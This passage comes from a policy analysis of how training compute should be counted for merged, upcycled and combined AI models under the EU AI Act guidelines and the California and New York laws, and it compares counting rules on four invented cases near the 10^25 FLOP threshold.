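It is less clear whether the compute used to train rejected merge candidates counts. The Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data they discard. If they generate 100 samples and train on the best 10, all 100 count, because they needed all 100 to find the 10. In the greedy soup that kept four of ten fine-tunes, the six rejects resemble the 90 discarded samples if a program ranks all ten and picks the four. If a researcher instead abandons six branches, works out what went wrong and trains four better ones, the six resemble failed experiments, even though the compute is the same. The rejects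 took about 6% as much compute as the base model's pre-training, so the classification matters only for models close to a threshold or for searches with many trained candidates.

### Crossing a threshold by merging

Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk threshold or they learn that it will. According to recital 112, providers know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold, because training takes a lot of planning, including allocating compute in advance. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the large pre-training run begins.

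This reasoning does not fit a merge. Suppose a company averages two models of the same architecture, each trained independently with 6e24 FLOP. Neither parent reaches the 1e25 threshold, but the merged model's cumulative compute is 1.2e25 FLOP. The averaging takes less than a second of computation, and the company may not have planned to cross the threshold when it trained the parents. The guidelines cover such cases in general terms, because they require a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

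The merged model may also be useless, as averages of unrelated networks usually are. Under the Act, a provider can argue in its notification that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and support this with benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its obligations continue while the Commission reviews the argument. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. This would count against a bad merge of two very large models, although its poor benchmark results should be enough for the provider's argument to succeed.

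The guidelines treat a developer's own merges differently from those of outsiders. The Commission admits that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it defines "model" broadly. A model begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the same provider later does to it, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. A company that merges its own fine-tunes of one base has therefore not made a new model, and it updates its existing documentation. Whether an outsider who merges the same files becomes a provider depends on how much they changed.

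### The one-third test for modifiers

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider. In the European Commission's view, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's FAQ describes such cases as exceptional, and most fine-tuning uses far less compute than that.

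The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. If the modifier leaves the model's size unchanged, the parameters cancel in the 6ND formula, and the modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model like B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the threshold is 2.8e22 FLOP, or 667 billion tokens. If the modifier doubles the number of layers first, each token takes twice the compute, so 333 billion tokens reach the threshold. With eight full-size experts, two of them active, it takes about 400 billion tokens.

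B is just under 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission wrote the test for models that are already general-purpose, but a larger model with the same design choices would have the same ratios.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original took. If it also cannot estimate the figure, it uses a fixed value instead:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the value is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3e24 FLOP.
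- Otherwise, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3e22 FLOP.

These fallback values are strict. A general-purpose model has normally used more than 10^23 FLOP, so a third of its actual training compute is normally more than 3.3e22. For example, Nvidia's further dense training of Nemotron-4 15B took 9.0e22 FLOP, an eighth of the original training compute. An outside company that did the same would be far below the actual one-third threshold of 2.4e23. If Nvidia had kept the number of tokens secret and nobody could estimate it, the same company would be above the fallback value and would count as a provider. Companies therefore gain nothing by not knowing the original compute, but they may count as providers only because the original developer kept it secret.

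The fallback value for general-purpose models would have been lower under the Commission's first proposal. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final text, notes that the draft set the threshold for these models at 10^22 FLOP. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 80 billion tokens. The Commission says it raised the threshold after removing research models by non-commercial groups from its list of examples.

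A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and summary of training content have to cover only the data used for the modification. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk obligations.

### Where the one-third test fits badly

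The test is based on the assumption that a small amount of additional compute makes a small difference. This is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, but less so for upcycling a parent model that had very long training. Marco-Mini's own training took about a fifth of the compute that went into Qwen3-0.6B. An unrelated company that built Marco-Mini would not have become a provider under the indicative criterion, even though it had turned a model with 0.6 billion parameters into one with 17.3 billion. The Commission could still treat a case like this as a significant change, because the criterion is only indicative. The Commission's annex includes an unnamed 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same figures as Qwen3-0.6B, as one of the examples behind the 10^23 threshold.

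Merges are harder still, because the test refers to one original model. Suppose an outsider downloads F1 and F2, the two fine-tunes of B, and averages them. If F1 is the original, the compute used for the modification could be any of three amounts:

- The averaging alone took 1.4e10 FLOP, practically nothing.
- The averaging plus the part of F2's training that F1 lacks comes to 8.4e20 FLOP, about 1% of F1's total.
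- The averaging plus all of F2's training comes to 8.5e22 FLOP, about 100%.

The outsider takes on a provider's duties only under the third amount. The Commission's annex, which defines "training compute" for modifiers, includes the training behind merged weights, and this supports the second or third amount. But the Commission's explanation of the test supports the first, because it expects a modification above the line to use a lot of new data, and the modifying company's duties concern that data. An outsider who only averages weights uses no new data and would have nothing to put in the summary. If the parents shared no ancestor, the second amount would be as large as the third, so the outsider would avoid a provider's duties only under the first.

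Successive modifications can also each stay below the test's limit while together adding a large amount of compute. Suppose a general-purpose model took 5e24 FLOP to train. Three unrelated companies modify it in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the model it downloaded. The totals are 6.5e24, 8.5e24 and 1.1e25 FLOP. The last model's cumulative compute is above the systemic-risk threshold, but each company added less than one third of the compute of the model it downloaded, so none became a provider under the indicative criterion. If each total were compared with the first model instead, the second company would count as a provider, because its model has 69% more compute than the first. The Commission doesn't explain which model in such a chain is the "original".

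In joint projects such as FlexOlmo, it may be unclear who has to add up the training compute. If different organisations develop a model for a consortium and the consortium places it on the market, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, although it decides case by case. The coordinator would then have to collect the training compute figures from every member.

### Legal force and a doubtful new date

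The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The 2025 annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI appears to be the current text, although Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes. The update mentions no rule that is missing from the 2025 text, and part of its description closely follows the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary of the 2025 guidelines. In late August 2026, the Commission's Swedish download page, *Riktlinjer om omfattningen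 av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), still gave the publication date as 18 July 2025.

### Different rules for different combinations

Erben and colleagues start from a principle similar to the Commission's in their study for the Joint Research Centre. Under their "inclusionary-by-default" principle, compute behind parameter updates counts unless a clear criterion excludes it. But they do not apply a single rule to every combination of models.

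| How the developer combines models | What counts |
|---|---|
| Merging models with a shared base | the base once, plus the separate training |
| Building a mixture of experts from several models | the largest parent, plus later training |
| Fusing models for different modalities, such as text and images | all parents in full |
| Running several models as an ensemble | no addition |

The study's rule for merges answers the question the Commission left open. The study reflects the opinion of outside experts, not the Commission's position, but it is the most direct support for counting shared ancestors once.

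The rule for mixtures of experts differs from the Commission's annex. In the study's example, a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Adding their compute gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest parent gives 10^25. The argument for the smaller figure is that capabilities do not add up as compute does. Ten models that each learned much the same things from web text do not contain ten times as much knowledge as one, and a single model trained with 10^26 FLOP would probably be far better than the combination.

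Nakamura and colleagues found a small benefit from separate training when they tested Branch-Train-MiX, which gives this argument some support. FlexOlmo's results are evidence against it. FlexOlmo is meant for organisations with different data, so each expert can add something the others lack. The largest-parent rule seems to suit parents with overlapping training best and specialists worst.

Erben and colleagues also worry about hidden compute. A developer could train ten models with 9e24 FLOP each and combine them. The largest-parent rule would count only 9e24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, and 8.1e25 FLOP would go uncounted. The reply is that splitting training this way is wasteful if the models' capabilities do not add up, so few developers would do it just to avoid regulation. This reply is weaker if a short period of joint training after the merge is effective, since only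 the compute for that training would be added to the largest parent's.

Adding the parents' training compute in full is easier to defend when the merger fuses modalities, because the parents have complementary abilities. A model that reads text and one that recognises images can together do something neither could do alone. However, the fused model does not necessarily reason as well as a text model trained with the combined compute.

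In an ensemble, several complete models answer the same question and a program combines their answers. Their weights remain separate, and each model can be tested against the threshold on its own. The boundary between ensembles and merged models is awkward for Branch-Train-Merge, whose branches can be used either way. The branches' training compute would be added together if they were averaged into one model but not if they were run as an ensemble, even though the ensemble has more parameters and may well be the stronger system.

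Erben and colleagues want compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability, so a counting rule should rank models in roughly the right order. Adding up all the compute behind a merged model could put a mediocre combination of ten models above a better model trained in one run, while counting only new compute would put nearly every merge at the bottom. They acknowledge that their advice rests on limited data and informal discussions with company employees, and that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

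### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition does not require the same company to have carried out the original run. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the resulting model appears to qualify as a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

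The duties, however, fall on frontier developers, and California defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The inherited compute makes the second company's model a frontier model, but on the most natural reading the company is not a frontier developer, because it used only 2e25 operations itself. A company that only averages other people's weights would be even further below the threshold.

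This arguably leaves the new model without a responsible developer, because the first company stays below the threshold and the second never reaches it alone. But a company with little compute of its own may lack the money and staff to meet a frontier developer's obligations, and it can hardly report on training it didn't carry out. The EU's one-third test similarly exempts modifiers that use little compute relative to the original model, but a modifier with a modest budget would still meet the test if the original model was small enough.

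California's definition is less clear when a model is merged from two others, because it refers to "the original training run" in the singular. If a company independently trains two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and averages them, it has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither run alone reaches the 10^26 threshold. It is debatable whether the merged model was "trained using" both amounts.

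An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, had a separate test for modified models. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than 10 million dollars. This compute threshold was close to a third of the main one, but it was a fixed amount rather than a share of the original model's compute. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

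The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Unusually, it also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A student model could therefore come under the law because of its teacher's training, which the European Commission leaves out of its count. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

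### Joint training and open models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposes adding the compute of several components if the developer trains them jointly. This works well for Branch-Train-MiX, where a final stage of training adjusts all the experts to one another. The proposal leaves unclear how to count the compute of a plain average of finished models, which involves no joint training.

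If the test excluded plain averages, developers could avoid the full count by merging models and doing no further training. Akiba and colleagues' merge of three models far outscored its best parent in Japanese mathematics without any joint training. This result limits one possible defense of the exclusion, that developers who skip joint training give up some performance because parts trained apart usually work less well together.

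Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should be able to leave out the compute used to create openly available resources, which would include open models. A developer who merges other developers' open models would then count little more than the new compute. This is reasonable because small developers often cannot find out how much compute their parent models took, and anyone can already download and use those parents.

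One objection is that a merge can do things that none of its parents can do, as the Japanese mathematics model did, so having public parents does not make it harmless. Letting developers exempt their own work would open a more serious loophole, because a company could publish a large base model, build a stronger one on it and report only the second stage. Casper and colleagues close this loophole by still counting resources that the same developer made.

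With this exception, the count depends on who built the model. Alibaba would have to include Qwen3-0.6B's training in Marco-Mini's total, while an unrelated company that built the same model could leave it out. That may be acceptable or even useful in a law meant to regulate large companies, but it is a poor way to compare models, because two identical models would have compute figures that differ by a factor of six.

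Epoch AI objects to plain sums because some operations improve a model more than others, and this objection applies to all these rules. The European Commission has providers count all operations equally, regardless of numerical precision, and its annex gives no extra weight to any stage of training. Equal weights are easy to apply and hard to manipulate, while a regulator using unequal weights would have to revise them whenever training methods changed.

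## Five counting rules applied to the same four models

The four rules for adding up inherited compute can give very different totals for the same model, and the from-scratch equivalent may match none of them. Four invented models show how far apart the results can be near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. (Case B is unrelated to B, the 7-billion-parameter model in earlier examples.)

- Case A, averaging: a company trains a base model with 8e24 FLOP, fine-tunes it in four ways with 6e23 FLOP each, and averages the four results.
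- Case B, upcycling: a company trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3e24 FLOP. It turns the model into a mixture of experts with 110 billion active parameters and trains it on 6 trillion more tokens, which takes another 3.96e24.
- Case C, growth: a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens (3.6e24 FLOP), enlarges it to 400 billion and trains it on another 2.5 trillion (6.0e24 FLOP).
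- Case D, joined experts: a company combines ten unrelated models, each trained with 3e24 FLOP, into one mixture of experts and trains the whole with 1.5e24 FLOP.

| Rule | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add every parent in full | 4 × 8.6e24 = **3.44e25** | 6.3e24 + 3.96e24 = **1.03e25** † | 3.6e24 + 6.0e24 = 9.6e24 † | 10 × 3e24 + 1.5e24 = **3.15e25** |
| Count shared ancestors once | 8e24 + 4 × 6e23 = **1.04e25** † | **1.03e25** † | 9.6e24 † | **3.15e25** |
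| Largest parent plus later training | 8e24 + 6e23 = 8.6e24 † | **1.03e25** † | 9.6e24 † | 3e24 + 1.5e24 = 4.5e24 |
| New compute only | about 8e11 | 3.96e24 | 6.0e24 | 1.5e24 |
| From-scratch equivalent exceeds 10^25 if the replacement share is | above 96% | above 96% | above 111% | above 28% |

Bold totals exceed 10^25 FLOP, and a dagger marks totals within the EU's error margin of that threshold. The new compute in case A is based on an assumed model size of 100 billion parameters.

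The European Commission's 30% margin applies to the reported figure, so if a model's reported total is between 7.7e24 and 1.43e25 FLOP, its true total could be on either side of the 1e25 threshold.

Nobody can measure the performance of an invented model, so the bottom row gives a break-even point. It is the share of the inherited compute that the old weights must replace for the from-scratch equivalent to reach 1e25 FLOP. In case D, 1.5e24 + share × 3e25 = 1e25, so the share is 28%.

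Training case C at its full size of 400 billion parameters on all 8.5 trillion tokens would take 2.04e25 FLOP. This figure is a reference point, not an estimate of the from-scratch equivalent, because a model trained that way would probably be better than case C. The figure would equal the from-scratch equivalent only if each inherited FLOP replaced four FLOP of training from scratch.

### Totals close to the threshold

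Half of the sixteen sums in the table are too close to the threshold to tell which side of it the model is on. Case B's exact total is 1.026e25 FLOP, but its provider could report 7.9e24 in good faith and stay within the margin. A notification requires two significant figures, and at that precision case A with the base counted once and case B both total 1.0e25.

Erben and colleagues propose that providers reduce the measurement error by estimating compute from both the architecture and hardware records, then taking the geometric mean. This could change the result for case C. If the hardware records gave a figure 1.4 times the formula's 9.6e24, the geometric mean would be 1.14e25, which is above the threshold. The annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which would give 1.12e25.

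They would also let providers leave minor operations out of their detailed accounts if these add up to less than 20% of the total and the regulator does not ask for them. In case A, three of the four fine-tunes together make up 17% of the total. If the provider could also leave them out of the total, this allowance, which is meant to save paperwork, would lower case A from 1.04e25 to 8.6e24, the same figure as under the largest-parent rule.

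Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator can concentrate on fewer models. All four models would then fall below the threshold under every rule, since no total in the table comes near 10^26. The rules would still disagree, but about models trained with roughly ten times as much compute.

### Double counting and missing figures

Only full addition counts the same operations more than once. In case A, it counts the base model four times, which overstates the compute performed by 2.4e25 FLOP. In case D, the parents are unrelated, so full addition counts no operation twice.

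The parents in Case D may still have learned some of the same things if they trained on similar text. Counting shared ancestors once does not correct for this overlap. The largest-parent rule does, but it leaves out nine of the ten training runs, and with them anything those nine models learned that the tenth did not.

The rules also differ in how much a developer has to find out. In case A, an outsider who does not know that the four fine-tunes share a base will get a total 3.3 times too high, which is a larger error than any from measurement. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an undated comment by the law firm Fenwick, warns that merging might make a model's training compute even harder to determine.

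Case D involves ten figures, but not all of them have to be accurate or even available. If the errors in the ten estimates are independent and each is about 30%, the error in their sum is only about 10%. Errors in the same direction would not cancel, for example if every developer left out the same kind of work. A company that has figures for only five of the parents still knows that the sum is at least 1.65e25 FLOP, which is beyond the 30% margin.

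The largest-parent rule requires only one figure, but the developer has to know that no other parent is larger. New compute is the easiest to measure because the developer's own records contain everything needed, and the from-scratch equivalent is by far the hardest.

### Fit with capability

Each counting rule assumes a value for how much training from scratch the inherited weights replace. Counting shared ancestors once assumes a replacement share of 100%, and counting only new compute assumes 0%. In case D, the largest-parent rule counts one parent in ten, so it assumes 10%. In case A, full addition assumes more than 300%, which nobody has shown for a merge.

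No rule fits all four cases. For case B, counting only new compute may come closest. In the worked examples from the scaling law for upcycling, the replacement share was never above 15%. At that share, case B's from-scratch equivalent would be 4.9e24 FLOP, about half its cumulative total. The law is based on models of at most 1 billion parameters, so this estimate is rough. For case C, Wang, Ding and colleagues found that grown models did about as well as models trained from scratch on the same total budget. If that held here, the full 9.6e24 FLOP would be about right.

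The result for case A depends on the chosen test. Its equivalent compute passes 1e25 FLOP if the average performs as well as the base would have with 25% more training. That may be true on a test of the four specialities but not on ordinary web text. In case D, the ten parents together need an equivalent compute of about 2.8 times that of one parent to pass the same threshold. Ten specialists might reach that, but ten models trained on similar text may not.

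The rules also rank the four models differently. Full addition puts cases A and D far ahead of B and C, while the largest-parent rule puts B and C ahead of A and D. The largest-parent ranking is more plausible if D's parents overlap, because D's largest parent had less than half as much training as the dense model behind case B.

Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, since this may reveal undercounting. This check would be useless for merges if developers reported only new compute. The developer of Case A would report 8e11 FLOP for a model that performs like one trained with about 10^25. The check would also flag every other successful merge of that size, even if its developer reported honestly.

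Some critics doubt that better counting would be enough. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, questions whether training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating a model's risk. It also argues that compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favor one technical method over another. The four cases support this criticism, because the compute total can depend on how a developer combines the parent models as well as on how capable the result is.

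### Designs that each rule rewards

Full addition gives a higher count for training in parallel than for training in sequence, even when both use the same compute. The company in case A used 1.04e25 FLOP to train four copies of the base side by side and average them, but full addition counts 3.44e25. If the company had trained one copy on all four datasets in turn, it would have used the same compute, and full addition would have counted 1.04e25. Erben and colleagues report that merging parallel branches is standard at some companies. They warn that thresholds create selective pressure and may lead developers to give up a promising technique because of how regulators count it.

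Counting shared ancestors once treats the sequential and parallel versions alike, but it can discourage developers from reusing old weights. In case B, the inherited 6.3e24 FLOP leaves room for only 3.7e24 of further training below the threshold. A company that trained the same architecture from random weights could use the whole 1e25, enough for about 15 trillion tokens. If the old weights give only a small head start, the rule would encourage developers to train from scratch, which produces a better model and keeps the reported total under the threshold but uses 2.5 times as much new compute as case B.

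The largest-parent rule leaves out most of the compute when a model has many parents of similar size. With twenty parents instead of ten, case D would still count as 4.5e24 FLOP, while its actual compute would rise from 3.15e25 to 6.15e25. Erben and colleagues saw no sign that developers were building models this way to avoid thresholds, but they add that regulators may have to count all the parents if that changes.

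Their study has different rules for different ways of combining models, so a developer can also lower the count by combining the same parents another way. The four fine-tunes in case A count as 1.04e25 FLOP when the company averages them. If it instead used them as experts in a larger model, they would count as 8.6e24 FLOP plus any joint training, so the company could add up to 1.4e24 FLOP of joint training without exceeding the threshold. The larger model could have a lower official total than the average, even though it would have more parameters and more training and might well be more capable.

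An ensemble avoids the sum because its models' weights stay separate. The law firm Fenwick describes a similar arrangement called mixture of agents, in which researchers combined six openly accessible language models. The combination outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to instructions. Each of the six had used less than 10^26 operations, and Fenwick finds it unclear how current thresholds would treat the combination. If the company in case D connected its ten models like this instead of joining their weights, each would count as 3e24 FLOP on its own.

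A rule that counts only new compute lets a company lower its count by dividing the work into stages, without changing the final weights. Case C counts as 6.0e24 FLOP if the 100-billion-parameter model was a finished product and as 9.6e24 if it was the first stage of a single project. The company could halve the lower figure by treating a checkpoint from the middle of the second stage as the parent.

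The from-scratch equivalent depends on performance, so it does not favor any construction method. But the result is lower if the model does badly on the chosen test or if the reference model has a very efficient training recipe. A developer who could choose the test or the reference model would have a reason to pick one that lowers the result, so an independent body would have to set both.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) contains the closest published proposal to a legal rule of this kind. It proposes adjusting thresholds for the compute that growth saves, estimated at 20 to 76%, and counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. If those savings apply to all of case C's 9.6e24 FLOP, training the model from scratch would have taken 1.2e25 to 4.0e25 FLOP, a range entirely above the threshold. However, at least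 one of the studies behind the savings estimate, on the LiGO method, apparently leaves out the small model's training. If the savings apply only to the 6.0e24 FLOP used after growth, the from-scratch figure is 7.5e24 to 2.5e25 FLOP, and case C could be on either side of the threshold.

### Who spent the compute, and why

The table treats all compute alike, whoever paid for it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting what a developer spends on a project. They judge an accounting standard by how hard it is to game, whether it discourages developers from reducing risks, and whether companies and jurisdictions can apply it consistently.

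To make gaming harder, they would count work that Erben and colleagues exclude, such as rejected branches. Suppose the company in case A trained ten fine-tunes and averaged the best four. Its total would rise from 1.04e25 to 1.4e25 FLOP, because the six rejected fine-tunes took 3.6e24 FLOP. A company would then gain nothing by relabeling useful work as a failed experiment. However, two companies with identical models could have different totals because one experimented more.

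The exemption for other developers' open models has a much larger effect. If the company in case D downloaded its ten parents from unrelated developers, it would count only the 1.5e24 FLOP of joint training. If ten organisations trained the parents in a formal partnership, Casper and colleagues would treat the partners as one developer and count 3.15e25 FLOP, 21 times as much for the same weights.

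A company's own open releases count only if they are recent. Casper and colleagues suggest a limit of about six months before work on the new model begins. The company in case B would therefore report 1.03e25 FLOP if it had published its dense model five months before starting work on the new one, and 3.96e24 FLOP if it had published it seven months before. Companies able to wait that long could still keep a base model out of the total.

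Casper and colleagues would exempt activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, so as not to discourage safety work. If one of the four fine-tunes in case A only taught the model to refuse criminal requests, the total would fall to 9.8e24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety is often hard to separate from capability and some safety techniques improve both. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others can audit. That seems reasonable for a separate fine-tuning run, but it would be much harder to apply to safety data mixed into a larger run.

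### The one-third test with several parents

The one-third test, which decides when an outside company that modifies a model becomes its provider, is easy to apply to cases B and C. Upcycling took 63% as much compute as training the dense parent, and the training after growth took 167% as much as training the small model. An outside company would therefore become a provider in both cases.

Case D has ten original models, and the European Commission refers only to one. The ratio could be any of the following:

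- The joint training compared with one parent is 1.5e24 / 3e24 = 50%.
- The joint training compared with all ten is 1.5e24 / 3e25 = 5%.
- If one parent is the original and the other nine are part of the modification, the ratio is 2.85e25 / 3e24 = 950%.

At 5%, the company that assembled the model would not become a provider under this test. Each of the ten original developers would remain responsible for its own model, trained with 3e24 FLOP. Nobody would be responsible for the combined model, although its cumulative compute under the Commission's annex is three times the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could still decide that joining ten models is a significant change.

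Comparing the joint training with a single parent better fits the purpose of the test, which is to identify modifications that significantly change a model. Case D differs greatly from any one of its parents. Adding parents makes the combination less like each of them, yet it lowers the ratio if the denominator includes them all. However, a rule that uses one parent would have to specify which one. Otherwise, if one of the ten had been trained with 6e24 FLOP, the company could name it as the original and get a ratio of 25%.

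The choice is harder when records are missing. The Commission's fallback value, for modifiers who cannot estimate the original model's compute, would be 3.3e22 FLOP here because none of the parents has systemic risk. The joint training in case D is 45 times that amount. The guidelines do not cover a company that knows the figures for nine parents but not the tenth. Under the all-parents reading, the nine known figures are enough to put the ratio below 6%, so applying the fallback value would make little sense.

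In case A, an outsider averages the four fine-tunes and does no training. If the modification includes the three fine-tuning runs that the first parent lacks, it amounts to 1.8e24 FLOP, or 21% of that parent's 8.6e24. With six fine-tunes instead of four, it would reach 35%, which would make the outsider a provider even though they still did no training.

The test's result can also depend on how a company divides its work. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to track their modifications continuously, because small changes might together create a new general-purpose model. If an outside company did case B's further training in four equal instalments, each would use 16% of the original model's compute. After the third, the total would be 47%, and on Orrick's cautious reading the company should already consider itself a provider.
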